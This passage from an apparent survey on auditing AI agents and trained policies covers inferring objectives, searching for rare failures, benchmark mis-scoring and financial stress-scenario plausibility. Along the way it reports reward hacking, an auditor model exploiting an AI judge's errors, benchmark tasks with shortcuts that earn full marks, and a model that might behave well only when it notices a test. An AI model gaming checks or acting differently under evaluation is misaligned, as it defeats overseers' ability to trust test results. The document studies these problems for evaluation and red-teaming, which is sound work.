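### What people want and what a model pursues

Researchers have since applied these methods to language models, in some cases to infer what people want. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes reward models that keep a distribution over their weights, so that developers can penalise answers whose score is uncertain. The model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a distribution over rewards from a few examples of someone's preferences. An auditor could sample objectives from such a distribution and score a finished model on each, as Brown and colleagues did with games.

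Others infer the objective a model appears to pursue. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained language models to avoid toxic text, then tried to recover that objective from the models' outputs. For each prompt, they compared a continuation from the trained model with one from the original model. They assumed the reward was a weighted sum of text features, gave the weights a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, and modelled the trained model's "choice" with the same kind of formula as the choice between couriers above. They updated the posterior in five rounds, each starting from the result of the last.

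The average inferred reward was higher for the trained model's continuation in 75% of pairs for a model with one billion parameters, and in 77% for one with eight billion. On a separate helpfulness task, it was higher in about 73% of pairs for both. When Bou and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts, the posterior variance of the reward separated the affected outputs from clean ones better than the average did. The variance scored 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average scored 0.63 to 0.70, and an ordinary toxicity classifier scored only slightly above 0.5.

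They also retrained the original model on the inferred reward. With posteriors from the second round onwards, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. With the first round's posterior, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing broken fragments.

Bou and colleagues present the shrinking posterior as evidence that they reduced the ambiguity about the objective. The logarithm of its volume fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. But accuracy on pairs slipped from 76.0% to 75.2%, so the much narrower posterior did not bring better results on this task, although the method did improve at judging single texts. Their approximation also treats the weights as independent, so it can look narrow even when very different combinations of weights fit the data equally well. They knew the right answer in advance, and their models are far smaller than today's leading ones.

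Two papers differ on the limits of this approach. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a trained model's implicit objective, then searches the reconstruction for features linked to reward hacking. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) expresses doubt that the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning hold for language model agents at all.

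To find failures, an auditor needs a probability distribution over what people want. If she instead uses an estimate of the objective the policy pursues, she will pass every policy. For example, if she assumes that F is good at pursuing its objective and infers that objective from F's behaviour, she will conclude that the weight on speed is above 4/7, where F has no regret. Such an estimate can still suggest where to look for failures.

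### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

The main objection to all of this is that behaviour doesn't determine the objective, so the prior decides the result. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that even unlimited data from a nearly rational agent leave one kind of change undetectable, in which

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

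for any function $\Phi$ of the situation, where $s'$ is the next situation. A courier might earn a bonus on entering a district and repay it on leaving. The bonuses cancel over a run, which shifts every policy's value by the same amount and leaves regret unchanged.

Other ambiguity matters a great deal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly which rewards several kinds of data fail to distinguish. If rewards may depend on the next situation, a reward can fit the training data perfectly and still take any average value wherever actions have different effects in the new environment. The forgotten lava is a simple case of this problem.

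Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove something stronger. People are not perfectly rational, so an observer must infer both a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the process that turns the reward into behaviour $p(R)$. Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. In particular, define $-p$ as the planner that does for each reward what $p$ does for its negative. Then

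$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

Someone who likes speed and pursues it well behaves exactly like someone who hates speed but always does the opposite of what they want. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help, because adding a minus sign to both the goal and the planning barely lengthens the description. Some absurd explanations, such as a planner that ignores its reward, are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complicated than these.

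They add that this is "no reason for despair". People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that can't come from observation alone. An auditor can also use such assumptions, for example that people seldom pursue the opposite of what they want, but she then has to defend them openly.

Better data can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between short pieces of behaviour can identify the reward of every possible step, given unlimited data and a known form of noise. The noise helps because people make more mistakes when two options are close, so the rate of mistakes shows how far apart the options are. Varying the environment also helps. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous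 even with unlimited ideal feedback, and recommends teaching in several. But Armstrong and Mindermann's problem can remain in any number of environments, because an observer who doesn't know how rational people are can explain their behaviour in each one with the opposite reward.

When the data don't show how probable each objective is, the auditor can still show how much the prior matters. Suppose she keeps the courier's range but lets the probability fall steadily from $w = 0.3$ to zero at $w = 0.9$. F's chance of failure rises from 21% to 38%, and its expected regret rises from 0.043 to 0.073. If the probability instead rises steadily from zero across the range, the chance of failure is 5% and the expected regret is 0.013. The worst-case regret is 0.19 under all three priors.

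## Searching for failing situations, and when a found failure can be trusted

The courier's chance of failure ran from 5% to 38%, depending on the auditor's prior. Many engineers avoid arguing over the prior by using a standard that everybody accepts, such as "don't hit the wall", and searching for situations in which the agent breaks it. A failure found this way is easy to replay, and developers can act on it at once by adding the situation to the training data, keeping it as a permanent test, and auditing the repaired agent again. If they instead find an objective on which the agent does badly, they have nothing to repair until people agree that the objective matters.

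### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Well-trained agents seldom fail badly, so random testing is slow. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. The median version they tested fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A tester who started it in random poses would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than its entire training took.

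Earlier versions of the same agent fall much more often. Uesato and colleagues therefore recorded each starting situation during training, whether the agent failed, and how far its training had progressed. From these records a neural network learned to predict $f(x)$, the probability that the agent fails when it starts in situation $x$. The search then repeats two steps:

1. Draw a batch of starting situations from the ordinary distribution.
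2. Run the real agent from the one with the highest $f(x)$, and stop if it fails.

The search uses a new batch of situations each time rather than going straight to the one with the highest $f(x)$ overall. The network may be wrong about that situation, and a new batch keeps the search from returning to the same mistake.

| Task | Random testing (median episodes to a failure) | Search with the predictor |
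|---|---|---|
| Driving without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid standing | 110,000 | 33 |

The median reduction was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Search time for the humanoid fell from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network.

A search that looks for trouble meets more failures than ordinary use would, so the raw count exaggerates the risk. Uesato and colleagues correct this by weighting each trial:

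$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is one if trial $i$ failed and zero otherwise, $p$ is how often situation $x_i$ comes up in ordinary use, and $q$ is how often the search picks it. If 1% of roads are icy and the search picks icy roads half the time, each crash on ice counts as one fiftieth of a crash. For the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. Random testing needed 510,000.

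The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to how the final version fails. If training removes the old failures and leaves a new kind, the network has no examples of that kind to learn from. A simpler method that replays situations where the agent failed during training has the same weakness, and it found no failures for one humanoid agent.

### Auditors trained to break an agent's rules

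For an agent built on a language model, the situation can be a whole conversation. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) train a small language model, the auditor, to play the customer of a flight-booking agent. The agent has 20 operating rules, such as quoting prices only in US dollars and getting explicit confirmation before it changes a booking. The auditor sees only the conversation, but the programs that check the rules also see how the agent uses its tools, which is the only place some violations are visible. When one customer asked for a flight without giving an origin, the agent asked for it but simultaneously ran a search without it, which broke a rule.

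In 50 test conversations, random customer scenarios exposed violations of one rule. An untrained auditor with 30 billion parameters found violations of seven rules, and the best trained auditors, with only four billion parameters, found violations of 12. A fixed script found violations of only one rule, and it caught up only when an expert supplied the triggers for each rule. Like these auditors, *CART* (2026) adapts its prompts to the model under test and finds weaknesses that replaying fixed cases tends to miss.

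The training reward largely determines what kind of auditor results. In *PROBE* it has four parts:

$$r = r_{\text{violation}} + a\,r_{\text{progress}} + b\,r_{\text{novelty}} + c\,r_{\text{plausibility}}.$$

The violation term gives full credit the first time the agent breaks a given rule in a conversation, half credit the second time and none after that, with more credit for severe rules. The progress term rewards reaching new stages, such as a booking, and the plausibility term penalises messages that no customer would write. The novelty term gives more credit for rules that the auditor has rarely caught the agent breaking. Its weight $b$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4 during training, so the auditor first learns to reach later stages and then to look for a variety of violations.

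With only the limit on repeat credit, an auditor recorded 1,914 violations per 100 conversations, but they covered only 11 rules. With the full reward and the same training algorithm, it recorded 1,176 violations of 12 rules. Mishra and colleagues treat a difference of one rule as a tie, so this comparison is weak evidence for the novelty term. Replacing the credit for each rule with a general reward for diverse violations had a clearer effect. For one training algorithm, coverage fell from nine rules to seven, although that auditor produced more violations than any other. Coverage evidently depends on rewarding distinct rules, though the exact form of the bonus seems to matter little.

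Auditors never saw the agent break some of the rules, but most of those rules apply to bookings and cancellations, which it rarely attempted. Over 90% of its tool calls were searches. In one conversation the auditor kept asking for eight seats, but the agent never tried to book them, so nobody learned whether it would have respected the passenger limit.

### Failures that belong to the test

Four of the 20 rules require judgement, and during training a language model labelled whether the agent had broken them. Two people labelled 208 of these cases, and the model's labels matched theirs on only 39.6%. One auditor had learned to exploit the model's errors. The model's count of violations of the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302 during training, but an exact check confirmed none of them. With exact checks for all 20 rules, the best auditors' total fell from 12 to 11.

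Errors of this kind are common even when no auditor benefits from them. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of cases the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its answer, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One agent correctly listed five book recommendations and was still marked as failing. Another had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The error rate varied from none of 24 verdicts on one benchmark to 21.7% on two others. Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so their figures don't measure how often agents pass when they should fail.

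Automatically built tests need even more checking. In *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), language models constructed new tasks for agents and a separate model reviewed them. In 1,451 rounds of construction, the reviewer found 565 cases in which a shortcut earned full marks, 323 in which the checker did not test for the outcome specified in the instructions, and 255 in which the checker imposed a requirement that was not in the instructions. Many of these tasks had already passed a simpler check, in which a reference solution had to succeed and doing nothing had to fail.

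### The worst of many noisy results

A search can also mislead even when every measurement is sound, because the worst of many noisy results usually looks worse than it is. Suppose the courier is late on 10% of deliveries in each of 20 districts. The auditor watches 50 deliveries in each district and reports the worst one. On average, she will see just over nine late deliveries there, or about 18.5%, nearly double the true rate. If she had picked one district beforehand, she would have had a 2.5% chance of seeing at least ten late deliveries. Across all 20 districts, the chance that at least one has ten or more is 39%. If she watches another 50 deliveries in the worst district, she should expect five to be late.

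A search over objectives has the same bias. Suppose the auditor estimates occupancy from a limited number of runs and knows the best available value for each objective. Her estimated regret $\widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}$ is then right on average for any objective she fixed in advance. For the witness it is too high on average, or at best exact:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \widehat{\mathrm{Reg}}(\pi, r)\Big] \ \ge\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, r).$$

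The search favours objectives that put weight on whatever the trained policy happened to do badly in the runs used for the search. Choosing the witness with half of the runs and computing its regret from the other half can remove this bias.

Several methods from 2026 build on this kind of split. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the overestimate that results when developers try many prompts and report the best score. On mathematics questions, the best prompt's score averaged 3.06 percentage points above the paper's reference figure, though part of the gap reflects a different rule for combining prompts. In simulations, the overestimate grew with the number of candidate prompts. The paper's correction freezes a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits fresh questions into two parts, using one to set each prompt's weight and the other to compute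 the score. This brought the average error close to zero.

An auditor who wants to know which kinds of input cause errors faces the same problem. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, start with a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compare the error rates of inputs with and without each one. They then shuffle the yes and no labels at random to create decoys, which have no real connection to the errors. With $L$ real properties and $K$ decoys, they estimate the share of false findings at a threshold $t$ as

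$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(t)}{\max(1, R(t))},$$

where $D(t)$ and $R(t)$ count the decoys and the real properties whose difference in error rates is at least $t$. Suppose there are 41 properties and 100 decoys, and ten properties and four decoys show a difference of 20 points or more. Chance alone would then produce about 1.6 of the ten, or 16%. The limit is 10%, so the auditor has to raise the threshold. Anything that passes must also show a difference of at least ten points, in the same direction, on questions that the auditor set aside.

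In one analysis, 20 properties initially showed differences of at least ten points. Only one passed a stricter test against the decoys, and its difference shrank from 36 points to five on the reserved questions. Much of the protection against false findings comes from the reserved questions, and the decoys have no clear advantage over ordinary statistics. When Repantis and colleagues simulated data with no real patterns, their method reported a false one in up to 8.5% of trials, compared with at most 1.6% for the standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The method also misses many real differences. With the 115 to 160 questions in each of their audits, it confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and a difference had to reach 36 to 47 points before the method confirmed it in 80% of trials.

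*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an audit of objectives. It compares ways of organising an agent's work, then searches for a mix of tasks on which the winner loses its lead. Giving some tasks more weight is equivalent to changing the weights in an objective. The search uses one set of tasks, and the mix is fixed before anyone sees the results on a second, reserved set. Each claim then gets one of five verdicts: confirmed, not confirmed, no acceptable mix found, too few reserved tasks that fit the mix, or an abstention because small changes in the data would have produced a different mix.

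In one trial, an agent with added planning and checking steps beat the basic version by 3.75 percentage points on the first 40 tasks but had no advantage on the other 40. Across two models, none of the 20 planned claims was confirmed. This is a reason to be cautious about the first result, but the experiment was too small to show that the two versions are equally good. In simulations with 200 groups of tasks, the method found a planted weakness only 64.6% of the time.

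### Longer searches that exploit a model's errors

Auditors often search inside a model of the world because running the real agent is expensive. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, show how this can go wrong when the searcher is a planner looking for a good sequence of actions. The planner tries 300 sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost according to a learned model, and samples new ones near those. On a task that involved getting through a door between two rooms, longer planning made the predicted cost fall steadily, but the plans got worse:

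| Rounds of planning | Share of plans that succeed |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 0.39 |
| 60 | 0.28 |

A plan can have a low predicted cost because it is good or because the model's prediction is wrong. The longer the planner searches, the more wrongly predicted plans it can find. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The predicted cost was almost useless for identifying these failures, separating failing plans from working ones with a score of 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing.

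Tian and colleagues recommend executing the plan after every round of the search and counting the problems that the planner solves in one round and loses in a later one. They also train a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, and penalise plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. The penalty raised the success rate after 30 rounds to 0.76. The problem was minor in six of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner they tested, which lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved.

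An auditor who replaces the cost with predicted failure runs the same risk. If she searches long enough for the situation that a model rates most dangerous, she may find the model's largest error. Uesato and colleagues avoid reporting such errors by running the real agent before counting anything as a failure. For objectives, the auditor can likewise recompute the witness's regret exactly, as Regan and Boutilier do after solving their relaxed program. Errors in the other direction are harder to catch, because when a model understates danger, as some of the banks' models did, the auditor has no failure to check.

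### What a repeat test can settle

Rerunning the agent in the same situation shows whether a failure was a fluke, but the auditor needs new situations to find out whether it reflects a general tendency. Huang and colleagues wrote an explanation for each failure and then built new tasks with the same supposed trigger but different data or subject matter. For instance, an agent that had computed a total but never saved the report might be given a database query whose result it also had to save. They tested 119 explanations this way. The error never recurred for 40.3% of them, and it recurred in at least two thirds of the new tasks, with at least three tasks tried, for only 16.8%. The original failures still happened, but a developer who assumed that each one reflected a general tendency would often have fixed the wrong thing.

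Xu and colleagues point out that more runs on the same tasks cannot replace new tasks. In the courier example, another thousand deliveries on one street would reveal nothing about the other streets.

Repeating a test on new data cannot reveal a faulty standard, because the repeat uses the same standard. The checker that rejected the correct list of books would reject it again. Similarly, we can use new deliveries to confirm that the fast courier, F, has a regret of 0.19 when speed has a weight of 0.3, but not to find out whether anyone gives speed that weight.

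### When a search finds nothing

When failures are rare, a test that finds none is weak evidence that a policy is reliable. The humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes would get through 10,000 random episodes without a fall 91% of the time. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of it, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result is worth. Suppose a bad model does harm on a share $p_1$ of prompts and an acceptable one on a smaller share $p_0$. After $n$ independent prompts with no harm, the odds that the model is the bad one change by a factor of

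$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n}.$$

With 520 prompts and harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 0.77. After a clean result, an auditor who initially gave a 50% probability that the model was bad would lower it only to 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same number of prompts would lower it to about 7%. A clean result can therefore be good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones.

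The same formula covers adaptive searches if $p_1$ and $p_0$ stand for the chances that the search finds a failure in a bad model and in an acceptable one. In Kaur's illustration, a search finds failures in 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single run that finds none divides the odds that the model is bad by nine. A search that finds failures in 90% of both leaves those odds unchanged, whatever the result. To estimate these chances, auditors would have to run the search on models whose faults they already know. The calculation fails if the model notices the test and behaves well throughout.

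Auditors rarely know how good their search is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds they get. It warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low.

Finding no failure is stronger evidence when the search over objectives is an exact worst-case search, because it covers the whole set of plausible objectives, though only for the situations the auditor measured. A search that gives only a lower bound on regret can miss a failure, because the true worst-case regret may be higher than the bound.

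### When the standard itself is in doubt

A search over situations uses a fixed standard, so it cannot find failures that the standard doesn't count as failures. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins earned a high reward under the standard for playfulness, so a search for low-reward answers would have missed them.

People can also disagree about a written standard. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked the verdicts of three AI judges and agreed with one of them on only seven of ten cases. The researchers attribute this to a misreading of the criteria. The person had apparently counted the behaviour only when it seemed serious enough, a condition the criteria did not contain. The researchers point out that adding this condition would change what the test measures. The changed test might be closer to what users care about, but rerunning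 the agent would not show which version is right.

*PROBE* has a similar ambiguity. Two of the rules behind most of its recorded violations require the agent to mention premium options and to suggest a round trip. An airline would count leaving out either as a failure, but a traveller on a tight budget might prefer it. An agent that always followed all 20 rules would pass every conversation and still annoy that traveller. A search over objectives could find the traveller's objective. If the airline accepted it, Mishra and colleagues' method could then search for conversations in which the agent pushes upgrades on people who have said they can't afford them.

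## What makes an objective or a scenario plausible

Whether the fast courier, F, fails its audit depends on which weights on speed are plausible. The rival schools disagree more about which weights are plausible than about how to search.

The most exact definition of plausibility comes from finance, where supervisors want stress scenarios that are severe but plausible. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) define "plausible" mathematically in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*. They want to keep banks from being alarmed by a very unlikely scenario, and from overlooking a harmful one because it hasn't happened yet.

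### Distance from the expected scenario

Breuer and colleagues measure how far a scenario $x$ lies from the expected one, $\mu$, with the Mahalanobis distance:

$$\mathrm{Maha}(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which the bank estimates from past data, records how much each risk factor varies and how the factors move together. The result is roughly the number of standard deviations between the scenario and the expected one, so a larger result means a less plausible scenario.

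Take an invented bank with two risk factors. Let $u$ be the rise in unemployment and $h$ the fall in house prices, both in standard deviations from their expected values, with a correlation of 0.5. Then

$$\mathrm{Maha}^2 = \frac{u^2 - uh + h^2}{0.75}.$$

If unemployment rises by two standard deviations and house prices fall by two, the distance is 2.3. If both rise by two, it is 4. The second distance is larger, even though the shocks are the same size, because house prices usually fall when unemployment rises.

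The search then looks for the largest loss among all scenarios within a distance $k$, which form an ellipsoid around the expected scenario. Suppose the bank loses €3 million for each standard deviation of unemployment and €1 million for each standard deviation of house prices. The standard deviation of its loss is $\sqrt{13}$, or about €3.6 million, and the worst loss within the ellipsoid is $k$ times that:

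| Limit $k$ | Worst loss | Rise in unemployment | Fall in house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €7.2 million | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | €10.8 million | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 4 | €14.4 million | 3.9 | 2.8 |

A higher limit on distance makes the scenario more severe but less plausible. The search also finds more severe scenarios than most that people pick by hand. For example, if house prices fall by three standard deviations and unemployment rises by 1.5, the distance is exactly 3, but the bank loses only €7.5 million.

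### Two managers with the same portfolio

Earlier researchers had set the plausibility limit by probability, for instance by searching the ellipsoid that contains 95% of all scenarios. Breuer and colleagues illustrate the problem with this using two managers who hold the same bonds in ten foreign currencies. One describes each yield curve (the interest rates for loans of different lengths) with seven numbers and the other with 15, giving them 150 and 310 risk factors. When both search the 95% ellipsoid, the second manager finds a maximum loss 1.4 times the first's.

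The extra factors add almost no information, but each is one more way for a scenario to be unusual, so the ellipsoid must grow to keep 95% of scenarios inside it. For normally distributed factors, the radius is 2.4 with two factors, 13.4 with 150 and 18.8 with 310. If the loss is linear in the factors, the largest loss inside the ellipsoid grows in proportion to the radius, so it is 1.4 times as large with 310 factors as with 150.

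The remedy is to fix the radius, as Breuer's *Overcoming dimensional dependence of worst case scenarios and maximum loss* also recommends. Adding irrelevant factors then doesn't change the maximum loss. The drawback is that a fixed radius covers a smaller share of scenarios as the number of factors grows. A radius of 3 covers 99% of them with two factors but only 47% with ten. But when the loss is linear and the factors are normal, the chance of a loss greater than the maximum within the ellipsoid is still about 0.13% in both cases, and a bank cares more about that chance than about the share of scenarios the ellipsoid contains.

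### Scenarios that leave something out

A scenario usually fixes only a few factors, such as "house prices fall by three standard deviations", and the bank has to decide what happens to the rest. It could leave them at their last observed values, set them to their ordinary expected values, set them to the values one would expect given the fall in house prices, or let them vary as they normally would after such a fall. Breuer and colleagues prove that the last two choices are equally plausible and that no other choice is more plausible. The reason is that the squared distance splits into two parts:

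$$\mathrm{Maha}^2(\text{all factors}) = \mathrm{Maha}^2(\text{fixed factors}) + \mathrm{Maha}^2(\text{the rest, given the fixed ones}).$$

The second part is zero only when the remaining factors take their conditional expected values. In the example, unemployment would be expected to rise by 1.5 standard deviations when house prices fall by three, which gives a distance of 3. If a bank ignores unemployment and leaves it at its ordinary expected value, the distance rises to 3.5 and the loss drops from €7.5 million to €3 million, so the bank tests itself against a scenario that is both less plausible and milder.

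The mistake can also make a scenario too harsh. *Macro Stress and Worst Case Analysis of Loan Portfolios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2008) examines a 20% fall of the euro against the Swiss franc. When the other factors stay at their last observed values, the distance is 5.59 and a portfolio of franc loans loses €64,204. When they take their conditional expected values, the distance is 4.91 and the loss is €53,337.

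These results require an elliptical distribution, such as the normal. For returns that don't fit one, *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (Sparviero and Viola, 2026) estimates the most plausible completion directly from past data. One version also builds the stressed market paths by resampling past observations close to that completion.

### A test of loans in Swiss francs

Loans in francs show how much a systematic search can matter. Breuer and colleagues model an Austrian bank that has lent €10,000 to each of 100 borrowers and expects a profit of about €16,000. In one version the bank lends euros, and in another it borrows francs and lends those.

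A cautious manager might test a recession in which the economy shrinks by 3%, at a distance of 5.42. The franc loans still have an expected profit of €15,950 in that recession, even if all the borrowers are in the weaker of two credit classes. At the same distance, the search finds a scenario in which the bank loses €98,101, more than the €80,000 of capital that regulators require for these loans. The search matters much less for the euro loans, whose expected profit is €14,249 in the recession and €13,291 in the worst scenario.

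The result for the franc loans depends heavily on the limit:

| Limit $k$ | Worst expected profit, weaker borrowers | Worst expected profit, stronger borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €15,959 | €15,409 |
| 2 | €15,400 | €14,855 |
| 3 | €1,631 | €14,339 |
| 4 | −€26,084 | €13,859 |
| 5 | −€73,257 | −€68,164 |
| 6 | −€136,000 | −€135,203 |

With a low limit, the worst scenario is a weaker franc, because the bank earns its margin in francs, which are then worth less in euros. With a higher limit, the worst scenario is a much stronger franc, which makes the debts so large in euros that many borrowers default. A manager who searched only nearby scenarios and scaled up the worst would therefore prepare for the wrong danger. For the stronger borrowers, the danger from a strong franc appears only when the limit rises from 4 to 5, and there is no mathematical reason to choose one limit over the other.

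The distances also depend on the years the data cover, here 1989 to 2005. If growth were normally distributed, a shortfall of 5.42 standard deviations would occur about once in 30 million years. Austria's economy shrank by more than 3% in 2009, the year the paper came out. More data would help only partly because, as *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) warns, a model can match the observed correlations and still get the structure of extreme events wrong.

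### Choosing the severity first

Frieder Mokinski, an economist at the Bundesbank, the German central bank, reverses the order. In Mokinski (2017), *A severity function approach to scenario selection*, the user writes a severity function $s$, which gives each scenario a number for how much it would hurt banks, and chooses a level $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.99$, only 1% of possible scenarios are more severe. The method then picks the scenario with the highest probability density at that level:

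$$\hat x = \arg\max_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(s(X) < s(x)\big) = \alpha.$$

With a linear severity function and a normal distribution, this has the same solution as the search for maximum loss. Surprisingly, the solution can move a variable in the direction that reduces severity. In one of Mokinski's examples, severity increases by 1 for each unit of the first variable and by 0.1 for each unit of the second, and their correlation is −0.5. The chosen scenario raises the first variable and lowers the second, in a ratio of 0.95 to −0.4. Lowering the second variable reduces severity only slightly, and it makes the combination much more plausible because the variables are negatively correlated.

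The same effect spoiled Mokinski's first scenario for German banks. The severity function gave most weight to short-term interest rates rising above long-term ones, which reduces bank profits, and less to weak growth. The search produced those interest rates, but with a slightly stronger economy than in the baseline forecast and unemployment of 4.9% in 2019 instead of 5.8%. Mokinski judged this too mild, required output to be 6% below the baseline after two years, and ran the search again.

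Clearing houses, which guarantee trades if one side defaults, use a similar idea to check existing scenarios. In *Analytical scores for stress scenarios*, Cohort, Corbetta and Laachir (2020) take the loss that a scenario causes and find the most plausible scenario with at least that loss. The score is the density of the original scenario divided by the density of the most plausible one. A score near 1 means that no scenario with at least that loss is much more plausible. When they added four scenarios to an existing six, the average score over 264 test portfolios rose from 0.42 to 0.53. For one portfolio, a new scenario caused 2.2 times the loss of the old one and was about 19 times as plausible, because the old one barely tested that portfolio's real weakness. Severity and plausibility therefore conflict only once the search has found the right direction. Cohort and colleagues take a good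 score to mean that there are no grounds for rejecting a scenario, and they leave the risk manager to decide whether to accept it.

### Limits on a whole distribution

Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, apply the limit to probabilities instead of single scenarios. The auditor starts with a best guess $P_0$ and considers every distribution $P$ whose relative entropy, a measure of how much $P$ differs from $P_0$, is at most $k$:

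$$D(P \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{P_0(x)} \le k.$$

Under some regularity conditions, the worst distribution is $P(x) \propto P_0(x)\,e^{\theta L(x)}$, where $L(x)$ is the loss in scenario $x$. Relative to $P_0$, it gives more weight to scenarios with higher loss, with $\theta$ just large enough to reach the limit.

This carries over to objectives. Suppose 20% of the people concerned are residents who give speed a weight of 0.3, and the rest are customers on whose objective F has no regret. F's expected regret is then 0.038. A limit of 0.1 on the relative entropy allows the share of residents to be up to 39.5%, and at that share the expected regret is 0.075.

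If the best guess gives residents a probability of zero, however, no finite limit on relative entropy will include them, because any distribution that gives them a positive probability has infinite relative entropy. Breuer and Csiszár don't consider this a serious obstacle in practice, since one can add distributions close to those in the set. That answer is reasonable when a smooth curve approximates a jagged one, but it doesn't help with a consideration that nobody thought of, such as lava in the robot's path.

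They also say that the auditor has to choose $k$ by hand. Economists at the European Central Bank have tried to base a related limit on experience. In *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios in EU-wide stress tests*, Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues (2025) measure how far a model's random shocks must shift to produce a scenario, on a scale from 0.5 (no shift) to 1 (an extreme shift). The European scenarios scored 0.81 in 2020, about 0.93 in 2023 and close to 0.90 in 2025. Figueres and colleagues suggest that a "severe, but plausible" scenario should score at least about 0.8. This limit still rests partly on judgment, because one reason for it is that earlier researchers had described a scenario with a score of 0.83 as unlikely but not completely implausible.

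A scenario's plausibility can also depend on the model used to measure it. The 2023 scenario is the least plausible on this scale. But Dallari and Gattini (2026) compare the scenarios with forecasts of economic growth and find that 2023 was one of only two rounds in the past decade that did not fall below the 10th percentile. Financial risks were high when supervisors designed the 2023 scenario, which made bad outcomes more likely.

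### From scenarios to objectives

These researchers wrote about loans and economies, not reward functions, so applying their lessons to objectives is an inference. The lesson of the two bond managers seems to apply directly, because adding irrelevant features to an objective should not change the verdict on a trained policy.

The share of objectives on which a policy fails can depend heavily on which features the auditor lists. If an auditor treats every division of weight between speed and safety as equally likely, policy F fails on 43% of objectives. Suppose the company then proposes ten more features on which F and G score the same, such as the colour of the van. If the auditor treats every division of weight among the 12 features as equally likely, speed and safety together get only a sixth of the weight on average, and F fails on just 2.4% of objectives. Near-duplicate features also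 skew the weights. An auditor who lists injuries, near misses and complaints separately, and speed only once, gives safety three quarters of the weight on average.

F's maximum regret stays at 0.4 no matter how many colours the company adds, because some objective still puts all the weight on safety. This kind of padding therefore doesn't affect a worst-case search unless the auditor defines the plausible set by a fixed probability. An auditor who reports shares or averages should first drop the features on which all the available policies score the same, and group the duplicates.

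The auditor also needs to put objectives on a common scale before comparing regrets. Dividing each regret by the gap between the best policy and having no courier makes more sense than dividing it by the gap between the best and worst available policies. With only F and G available, the second method gives the worse courier a regret of 1 on every objective, even at a weight of 0.57, where the two are almost equal. The result of the first method depends on the score for having no courier. At a weight of 0.3, F forgoes 26% of the possible benefit if that score is zero and 79% if it is 0.5. But residents and customers can at least discuss what having no courier would be like.

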